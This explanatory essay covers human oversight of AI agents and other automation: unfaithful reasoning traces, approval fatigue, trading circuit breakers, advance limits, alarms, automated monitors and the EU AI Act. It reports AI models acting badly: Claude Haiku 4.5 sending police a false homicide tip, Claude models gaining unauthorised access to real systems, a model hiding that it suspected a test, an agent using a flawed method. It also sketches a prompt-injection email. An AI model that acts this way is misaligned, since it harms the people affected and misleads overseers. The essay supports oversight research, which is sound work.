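Investigators deciding who was responsible also need to know what each person could see at the time. Otherwise, they may blame an operator for missing something that was obvious only afterwards. Hawley made this complaint when an army board decided that the Patriot crews had enough evidence to abort their missiles. A time-stamped recording of the operator's screen would be better evidence of what the operator could see than any explanation of the algorithm.

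To appeal, the person affected needs a reason they can dispute. A bank customer told only "Your account matched a fraud pattern" has nothing specific to answer. If the bank says it froze the account because of a large payment to an unfamiliar name, the customer can show a tenancy agreement naming the payee as their new landlord. An employee with the authority to lift the freeze can then do so, so an explanation given after the action can still change its outcome.

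The bank may not want to give the full reason, because criminals could use it to avoid detection. The committee raises a similar problem for military systems, whose reasons may be classified, and says that nobody yet knows how withholding those reasons affects users. The bank could instead let an independent reviewer see the full reason, but the customer would have to rely on the reviewer to spot a mistake that the customer might have recognised at once.

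## Can people follow AI agents as they work?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out many steps with software tools. Most agents display their plans, reasons and actions as they work. The pilots of the 737 MAX had nothing to read about MCAS, but people who supervise agents usually have more than they can comfortably read, and some of it is inaccurate.

### From a goal to an action

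Suppose the coastguard officer types, "Send every station a list of who is on call this weekend." The language model makes a plan, then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that ordinary software can carry out, such as a search of the shared folder for staff lists. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model writes another tool call, or changes the plan if the result was unexpected, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final report.

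| What the officer sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Find the staff list, check it against the leave calendar, email the stations |
| Reasoning trace | There are two staff lists. The one named "final" is probably current |
| Tool call | Open "on-call list final" |
| Approval request | Send this email to five stations? |
| Final report | This weekend's on-call list has gone to all five stations |

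In this invented case, the "final" list is a year old. The approval request comes just before the harm, but it would look much the same if the agent had opened the right list. To catch the mistake, the officer must recognise that the names are wrong or notice one sentence in the reasoning trace.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the distance between what a user asks for and what an agent does. People handed over only the action to most earlier automation, but they also hand over to an agent the judgement about how to do it. The officer never told the agent how to choose between two lists, and probably didn't know that it would have to.

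The tasks have also become much longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. METR's tasks are largely software work. An agent may finish them in far less time than a person would, which leaves its user less time to follow.

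Even a small task can produce a long record. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check how the system reached its answer.

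### A right answer by the wrong method

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab work in a way scientists would accept. The team writes repeatable tasks, runs the agents on them, and examines the results and logs afterwards.

One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the team's allowed margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

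Then they looked at how the agent had worked. It had skipped the averages for individual flies and used the speeds of one fly with a lot of tracking data for the whole group. By chance, that fly's average speed was close to the group's. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Some invented speeds, in millimetres per second, show why this matters.

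| Fly | Light on | Light off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 4 | 6 |

An agent that used only fly B would report the correct averages, but if it used only fly A, it would overstate the effect of the light by a third. Even with fly B, the scientists wouldn't learn how much the flies differed, which they need to know to judge whether the light had a real effect. A user who checked only the numbers would accept the file and might use the same agent on the next batch of flies.

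Passi and Singh argue that users can oversee a system only if they know what it can and cannot do, can observe its actions, can control its behaviour, and can intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. However, a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and the builders of the agents they studied had put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control.

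The fly researchers had the unusual advantages of knowing the correct method, having the logs, and running a test whose result nobody was waiting for. Most people who audit an agent's work afterwards, when any damage has already happened, have to piece together what it did from plans, reasoning traces, tool calls and stored notes. They often don't learn why the agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

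People monitoring an agent live must do the same reading under time pressure, while the plan may be changing. Passi and Singh therefore think builders should show the few cues that would reveal a serious mistake while the user can still correct it. Ryo demonstrated such a cue for a task where an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two waves out of step. If it doesn't, a scientist can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

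But Ryo also described an error that this plot would miss, because a check of this kind reveals only mistakes that change the pattern. Some programming languages number the first video frame zero and others number it one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame, while the waves still alternate and the analysis looks reasonable.

Users can also try to prevent mistakes by setting limits beforehand on what the agent may do and giving it guidance on how to do it. This resembles Miller's remedy of agreeing on the plan in advance. The laboratory team disagreed about how much guidance to give. A sparse prompt left the agent to find a method, while a full one supplied intermediate steps and notes on the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a full prompt could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test. In one small trial, the agent did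 slightly worse with the sparse prompt but cost more to run with the full one.

Ordinary users don't mind if the prompt reveals the solution. But if they have to spell out every step, they have already done much of the work, and they may still leave out a step that seems too obvious to mention. A biologist who always averages each fly's measurements first might never think to write that down.

Passi and Singh don't say how often agents fail in these ways. Their cases are good evidence that a correct result can hide a bad method, but weaker evidence of how much checking a typical task needs.

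### Can the reasoning trace be trusted?

A user who wants to know why an agent did something will naturally look at its reasoning trace, the text the model writes before it answers or acts. A trace can be clear and sensible without accurately showing what led to the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without hints about the answer. In the cases where a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, someone reading the trace would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint that had prompted it.

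Those models are now old, but the problem seems to have continued. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that the model suspected it was being tested and didn't mention it.

Traces are still useful. The officer should check the staff list if the trace indicates that the agent was guessing which one was current. But a trace that mentions no problem is weak evidence that there is none. The software's log of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did because it doesn't depend on the model's account, though it doesn't show why the agent did it.

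### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents live, and most never looked at the agents' reasoning on their own initiative. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and said the wrong ones sounded as confident as the right ones.

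Noticing a problem early did not always help much either. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers did most of their supervision before and after the run. They set limits, drafted plans with the agent, divided work into small pieces and reviewed the finished code. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite some time working out how to change something as small as a font size. If they asked the agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had altered something else.

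To cope, they took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four, and each has an obvious weakness.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent followed its plan | The agent may have changed course |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests cover only what somebody thought to test |
| Skim the work for anything odd | A serious mistake can look ordinary |
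| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer is least able to spot mistakes there |

The fly analysis would have passed the second of these, because its numbers were within the permitted margin. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is fair when the stakes are low. Developers let agents run freely on prototypes, but one developer who had to answer for production code in meetings read and approved every line.

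Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues think this may be why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. An early mistake has more time to spread in a longer task, so the same habits could now be riskier.

In a smaller study of how teams are changing their methods, *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) surveyed 50 people from a Swiss university's alumni network and interviewed five of them. One interviewee, a software architect, estimated that reviewing code an AI had produced in one go took three to four times as long as generating it. At that rate, an agent that wrote code all day would need three or four full-time reviewers, and a single reviewer would build up a backlog, as the officer did with the drones.

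An engineering manager said that changes made with AI had accumulated over several months without enough review, and that this backlog eventually forced the team to throw away a substantial feature and rebuild it. Another participant described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

The teams responded by spreading supervision over several layers. They wrote down their conventions and plans for the AI beforehand, used automatic checks to reject code that broke a rule, and kept human reviewers for questions that no rule could settle, such as whether a design suited the rest of the system. The architect spent two-thirds of the working time refining specifications.

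One engineer no longer expected people to understand every line of code, as long as they could find out how the system worked when they needed to diagnose a fault. The architect thought the right standard depended on the job. Someone should understand every statement in a database migration, because a mistake could corrupt a company's records, but that level of understanding may not be necessary for a short-lived prototype.

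These figures are individual estimates, and the engineer is one of the paper's two authors. The survey suggests the layers are not yet common practice, since only 13 of the 50 respondents gave their tools standing instruction files. Stolze and Strässle also cite an experiment with 151 professional developers, which found no significant difference in ease of maintenance between code written with AI and code written without it. AI help therefore doesn't always make code unmanageable for a team, though this may not hold for code that an agent writes almost alone.

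### Do approval requests work?

An approval request should let the user stop an action before it happens. But people who face one request after another may stop paying attention to what they are approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) and other sources call this approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. As with the officer's decision aid, the overall rate doesn't show how many harmful requests people reject, so it doesn't show fatigue on its own. If 20 requests in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent. A reviewer who approved 93 per cent might have rejected all 20 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, or approved all 20 and rejected 70 harmless ones.

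Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. As they gain experience, users may be moving from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong, which could be a sensible use of attention. However, people also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds, so the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes they caught.

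### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that people get tired of approving things. They start from Bainbridge's point that skills fade when a machine does the work. Someone who mainly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing the work, searching for evidence and questioning conclusions. Judging the agent takes those same skills, so the person gradually gets worse at it.

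Parts of this argument have much better evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People often accept a system's wrong output | Measured in many experiments |
| People who have relied on more automation do worse when it fails | Measured, mostly with students in short experiments |
| Overseeing agents for months weakens the skills that oversight needs | Inferred from research on other tasks and from users' own reports |
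| Careless approvals then train agents to be easier to approve | Proposed as a possible feedback loop |

For the third claim, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss among people using automation and AI, including early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have lower connectivity between parts of the brain. They may only have been making less effort at the time, and writing an essay with help is different from supervising an agent. The interviews with developers describe shortcuts but don't show that those developers' skills declined over time. The sources also aren't fully independent, since Passi is an author of the interview study, *The Oversight Fallacy* and Mitchell and colleagues' paper.

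The feedback loop is more speculative. Developers train models partly on human feedback, and may judge an agent by how often users approve its work. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary reads well, the approval counts as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage more careless approval. Mitchell and colleagues support one step of this loop with research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but they cite no study that measures the whole loop.

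Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and the higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users might be an early sign of adaptation.

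Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that better software can't prevent fatigue if an employer schedules long approval sessions. The experiments on transparent displays support them here, since people often missed mistakes they could have found using the display.

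The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once models reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences depends on ratings from the same tired people. But more reliable agents could still reduce total harm even if their users became worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

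An employer could test the paper's central claim by planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Suppose reviewers caught eight in ten planted errors during their first month and five in ten after a year, while colleagues who still did most of the work by hand stayed at eight. That result would be much stronger evidence for the claim than any the paper cites.

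### A record that nobody read

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia on 18 July. It had reached a page with a police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

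Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to send in forms. Whoever wrote the instructions tried to steer the agent in advance but did not foresee this case.

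The test record contained the tip from the night the model sent it, and a person could have read it in a few seconds. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police hadn't known about it either, because the email notifying them had gone to spam. They publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Bot Mutiny reports. As with Knight Capital's 97 emails, the information was available and easy to understand, but nobody looked at it in time.

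Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes this and other unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. In Philadelphia this was partly luck, because the spam filter kept the tip from investigators. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

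*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which dated from January, and Anthropic found that set only in August.

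The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute without stopping would need more than 900 years to finish. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Those would still take that person more than 17 years, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

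## What can be done where no one can follow in real time?

When nobody can follow a system's actions as they happen, its owner can pause it, limit beforehand what it may do, show people only the unusual cases, choose simpler automation, or check the results afterwards. Each of these options still requires someone to understand something, though often it is someone other than the operator, or something other than the system's actions as they happen.

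### Pausing the system

Stock exchanges have long experience of pausing automated trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices swung violently, and automated traders made the fall worse by reacting to one another. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes how the exchanges responded, first with a trial of pauses in single stocks and then with the present scheme, limit up-limit down.

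Computers average each stock's price over the past five minutes and block trades too far from that average. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent either way, so a stock averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that limit. Otherwise the exchange stops trading in that stock for five minutes and, according to LULD Plan, the scheme's website, can add five more.

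Separate rules stop the whole market, as NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* explains.

| Trigger | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| One stock stays at its limit for 15 seconds | That stock | 5 minutes, or 10 if extended |
| The S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close | All US shares | At least 15 minutes |
| The index falls 13% | All US shares | At least 15 minutes |
| The index falls 20% | All US shares | The rest of the day |

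The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each happen only once a day and not after 3:25 p.m., according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 countdowns and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. About eight in nine countdowns therefore ended without a pause.

During a pause, traders have to find out whether the price reflects real news or a mistake. They can do this without understanding every program in the market, but five minutes may not be enough. Knight Capital's staff misdiagnosed their faulty router during the 45 minutes it ran. A trigger based on prices also misses faults that barely move prices, such as a program that keeps buying slightly high and selling slightly low.

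Most of the evidence that these pauses work comes from the people who run them. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges cite trial-period data, their own studies and studies by the SEC's economists as evidence that the scheme reduced price swings. They designed it to do that, but smaller price swings don't show that traders made better decisions after a pause. The exchanges also want price limits for overnight trading, and concede that these could make prices slower to reflect what shares are worth. If bad news makes a $25 share worth $15, nobody can sell it at $15 until the limits move or trading resumes without them.

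A halt may even cause the panic it is meant to prevent, since traders who see one coming have a reason to sell before it starts. In 1998 the SEC raised the Dow Jones drop that triggers the first market-wide halt from 350 points to about 900, out of concern that halts came too quickly and might spark panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

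Pausing works for share trading because a sale can wait five minutes. A drone that pauses has to hover, which drains its battery, and a missile defence crew that pauses may be killed. The owner can instead run a system permanently at its reviewers' pace, but that gives up speed that may have been the reason for buying the system.

### Limiting in advance what it may do

An AI agent chooses its actions as it runs, so nobody can inspect them beforehand. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, thinks it may be impossible in practice to prove that such a system will never choose a harmful action. Foster recommends enforcing the important limits in a small separate program that every action has to pass through, so that engineers have to verify only that program. If the coastguard's agent has no permission to email anyone outside the service, the program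 blocks any such email the agent tries to send.

When people set limits on an agent in advance, they do the work of understanding before it acts, as in Miller's displaced transparency. Whoever sets the limits has to know which actions could do harm and what each permission allows, but doesn't need to know how the agent reasons.

An enforced limit is stronger than an instruction. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to make destructive submissions, but this worked only if the model classified a tip to the Philadelphia police as destructive. Software that blocked all web forms would have stopped the false tip, but it would also have blocked many harmless tasks. The US Air Force tanker's version of MCAS had a built-in limit of this kind and pushed the nose down only once.

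A limit on each action doesn't necessarily limit the total. An agent that may spend up to £50 at a time without approval could make a hundred purchases and spend £5,000 without breaking the rule, so it also needs an overall budget. Foster points out that stopping an agent after it has used up its budget may be too late, and wants software that predicts the cost and intervenes earlier. An abrupt stop can also leave a job half done. For example, if an agent is stopped while updating the rota for five lifeboat stations, three might be working from the new rota and two from the old one.

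Foster also wants an agent's tools to mark which actions it can undo, so that irreversible ones need stronger justification. For example, the agent could move a file to the recycle bin on its own but would need a person's consent to delete it permanently.

A harder problem is that an agent reads web pages and emails the same way it reads its instructions. Someone could send the coastguard an email saying "Forward the staff list to all stations". If the agent is allowed to read the staff list and email the stations, it could obey without exceeding its permissions, and send everyone's home address to people who shouldn't have it. The person who set the limits approved each action separately and never considered the two together.

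### Showing only the exceptions

An operator who can't watch everything can have an alarm flag only what looks wrong. This saves attention, but the operator now depends on the alarm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the operator has time to check 40 properly. The operator can set the alarm in two ways.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions it flags | 90% | 60% |
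| Share of harmless actions it flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 100 | about 10 |
| Harmful actions the operator finds | about 3 | 6 |

The sensitive alarm flags more of the harmful actions, but it also produces 109 alarms. An operator who can check only 40 of them, in no particular order, will find about three of the nine harmful ones. The strict alarm lets the operator find twice as many, although it fails to flag four harmful actions. This assumes that the operator checks the fortieth alarm as carefully as the first.

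A short automatic delay can reduce the number of alarms. The exchanges' 15-second countdown does this because most price problems disappear before anyone has to stop trading. Such a delay works only where a problem can wait that long and a false alarm will clear up by itself.

Missed alarms are harder to manage because nobody sees them. Anthropic's first search for security incidents, for example, missed one of the four. To know how far to trust the absence of an alarm, an operator needs an estimate of how often the alarm misses something, and someone has to check a sample of unflagged actions to get it.

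Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer has to interpret an alarm as well as notice it. That may be difficult for someone who sees only exceptions. For example, an officer who has never watched a drone fly a normal circle will struggle to say what is odd about the one on the screen.

### Choosing simpler automation

Foster places automated systems on a scale from fixed procedures to systems that make up their own course of action as they go. Adjustable rules come just after fixed procedures, followed by planners that search for a solution within a model that engineers have written. People can inspect and test the rules of a fixed procedure before anyone uses them.

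The coastguard could replace its learned aid with two rules: after sunset it sends the drone, and before sunset it sends the nearest vehicle. An officer could learn these in a minute and predict every choice. But under these rules the coastguard would send the drone into a gale, and each exception it adds would make the procedure longer and harder to remember.

Simple rules also help only if operators know them, and the 737 MAX pilots knew nothing of the one that MCAS followed.

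The coastguard could also keep the complex aid but have it only compare the vehicles, leaving the choice to the officer. The pooled experiments on degrees of automation give some support for this, since people coped much worse with a breakdown when the automation had also been choosing the action. However, the officer may not have time to make every decision.

### Checking the result instead of the process

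In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about a century of work. People didn't need to follow that work, which would have been impossible, because a computer checked the finished proof.

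Every line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines, or from accepted starting points, by one of a fixed list of rules. A fairly small program can check each line in turn and reject the proof if any step is invalid, whether the agents found it by insight or after a million failed attempts.

People still have to understand what the proof proves. A reader who overlooked the words "smooth outside force" would think the theorem covered fluids with no force acting on them, which is a different problem. A computer can't check whether a formal statement means what its authors intended. Suppose a programmer wants software to sort a list of names and asks for a proof that the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

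Most tasks have no such test. The biologists' agent produced fruit fly speeds within the permitted margin by using one fly to represent the whole group, so a bad analysis passed their test. Nobody can write down an exact condition that a good search plan must meet. If the drone finds no kayaker, the plan may have been poor, or the kayaker may have been somewhere else, and the officer can't go back and try another plan to find out.

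A bad proof does no harm before someone checks it, so 10,000 agents can produce thousands of failed proofs and discard them. Actions such as sending an email take effect immediately, but developers can sometimes have the agent work on a copy of the data or in a simulator first, and check the outcome before anything real changes.

An expert who can recognise a bad result but has no time to inspect every result can check a random sample, which helps catch common mistakes. If 5 per cent of results are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the chance is about 6 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to supervise an agent that files documents, but a poor way to supervise one that could cause a disaster with a single error.

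### Automated monitors

An automated monitor can read as fast as the system acts and can block an action before a person would notice it. Some monitors read an agent's messages and actions, while others use text translations of a model's internal activity. People then no longer have to follow the system, but they do have to know what the monitor checks for, what it misses and what it does when a result is uncertain. If nobody can explain the monitor's decisions either, it has the same transparency problem as the system.

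Adding monitors helps less if they share weaknesses. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions would together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10 per cent if they missed the same ones. Foster raises the question of how a less capable supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI. This category covers systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

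Article 13 covers what the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). It must also come with complete, correct and clear instructions. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists methods for explaining AI models as one way to help meet these duties.

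The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". No court has yet decided what would satisfy these requirements, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| Overseers must be able to | Options that help | What remains difficult |
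|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Simpler automation, exception alarms | Knowing what the alarms miss |
| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI | None directly | Awareness may not change what people do |
| Interpret its output correctly | Simpler automation, checking results | Most outputs have no exact test |
| Ignore, override or reverse its output | Pausing before an action takes effect | Some outcomes are final |
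| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Pausing, limits set in advance | Some systems have no safe way to halt |

Limits set in advance fit the article well, because it allows providers to build oversight measures into a system before they sell it. But limits alone would probably not be enough, and neither would an automated monitor, since the article requires that people be able to oversee the system while it runs.

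Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a human must be able to intervene. A provider could fit a stop button to a system that does its damage in half a second and claim to have complied. A regulator could reasonably reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, but the text doesn't settle the question.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products, they will now apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, but by October 2026 only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the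 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences with different needs: users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues described in *IEEE P7001* (2021), level 1 for users means a manual and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 a user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

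The separate scores are useful for fast systems. An automatic trading program could score high for investigators because it keeps a complete log, and low for users because they couldn't read an explanation in time. But the top level for users isn't the best one for every job. An operator with three seconds to act can't do much with a continuous explanation, but could use the "what would you do if" answers of level 4 to prepare the day before. The levels describe what information a system gives, so a high score doesn't show that anyone understood that information or could act on it.

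### Should the law rely on a human overseer?

Liu and Xu argue for human control mainly so that someone can be held responsible when a system causes harm. People cannot trace a decision to anyone if everyone has handed control to the machine. Liu and Xu would let AI handle low-risk routine work alone, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to a person when the risk is high, as with surgical robots and autonomous weapons.

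There are also practical arguments for requiring human oversight. A person may notice an unfair decision that no alarm was designed to catch. A duty to make oversight possible also obliges companies to provide controls and information they might otherwise leave out. Such a duty would have made it hard for Boeing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

But Liu and Xu also accept that autonomous systems act faster than people can react, making direct supervision impossible. In missile defence, the decision that by their reasoning most needs a person also leaves that person the least time to make it.

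The main objection is that a human overseer can make a system look safer than it is. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control" when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. If something goes wrong, the overseer may take the blame for a decision the designers or the employer made.

In a workshop study, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests, and told them that university regulations required a human check. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The task was artificial, but a real university with the same rule and time limit could truthfully say that a person had overseen every mark, even if the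 checking was ineffective.

Some of Article 14's safeguards may be weak. The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, yet in one of the Western Australian experiments, telling people to take their time and look carefully did not make them use the aid more accurately. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two people can catch more errors than one, but Gaube and colleagues found a risk, in a hiring example with two official overseers, that responsibility would be diluted between them.

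Both sides of this argument can define oversight more broadly than one person watching a screen. Gaube and colleagues also count as overseers the people who redesign the system or enforce the rules. They accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits built in before use. For those systems, the law could place the main duty on whoever sets the limits and decides whether the system is fit to run, since they have time to understand what they are approving.

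Where the law relies on an overseer, it could require evidence that the overseer catches mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how hard this is to test in general. A deployer could start by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for agents, in work done at the ordinary pace. If overseers caught 45 out of 50, the regulator would have reason to rely on them for errors of that kind. If they caught 15, the deployer would have to slow the work down or show that its other safeguards could stop the rest.
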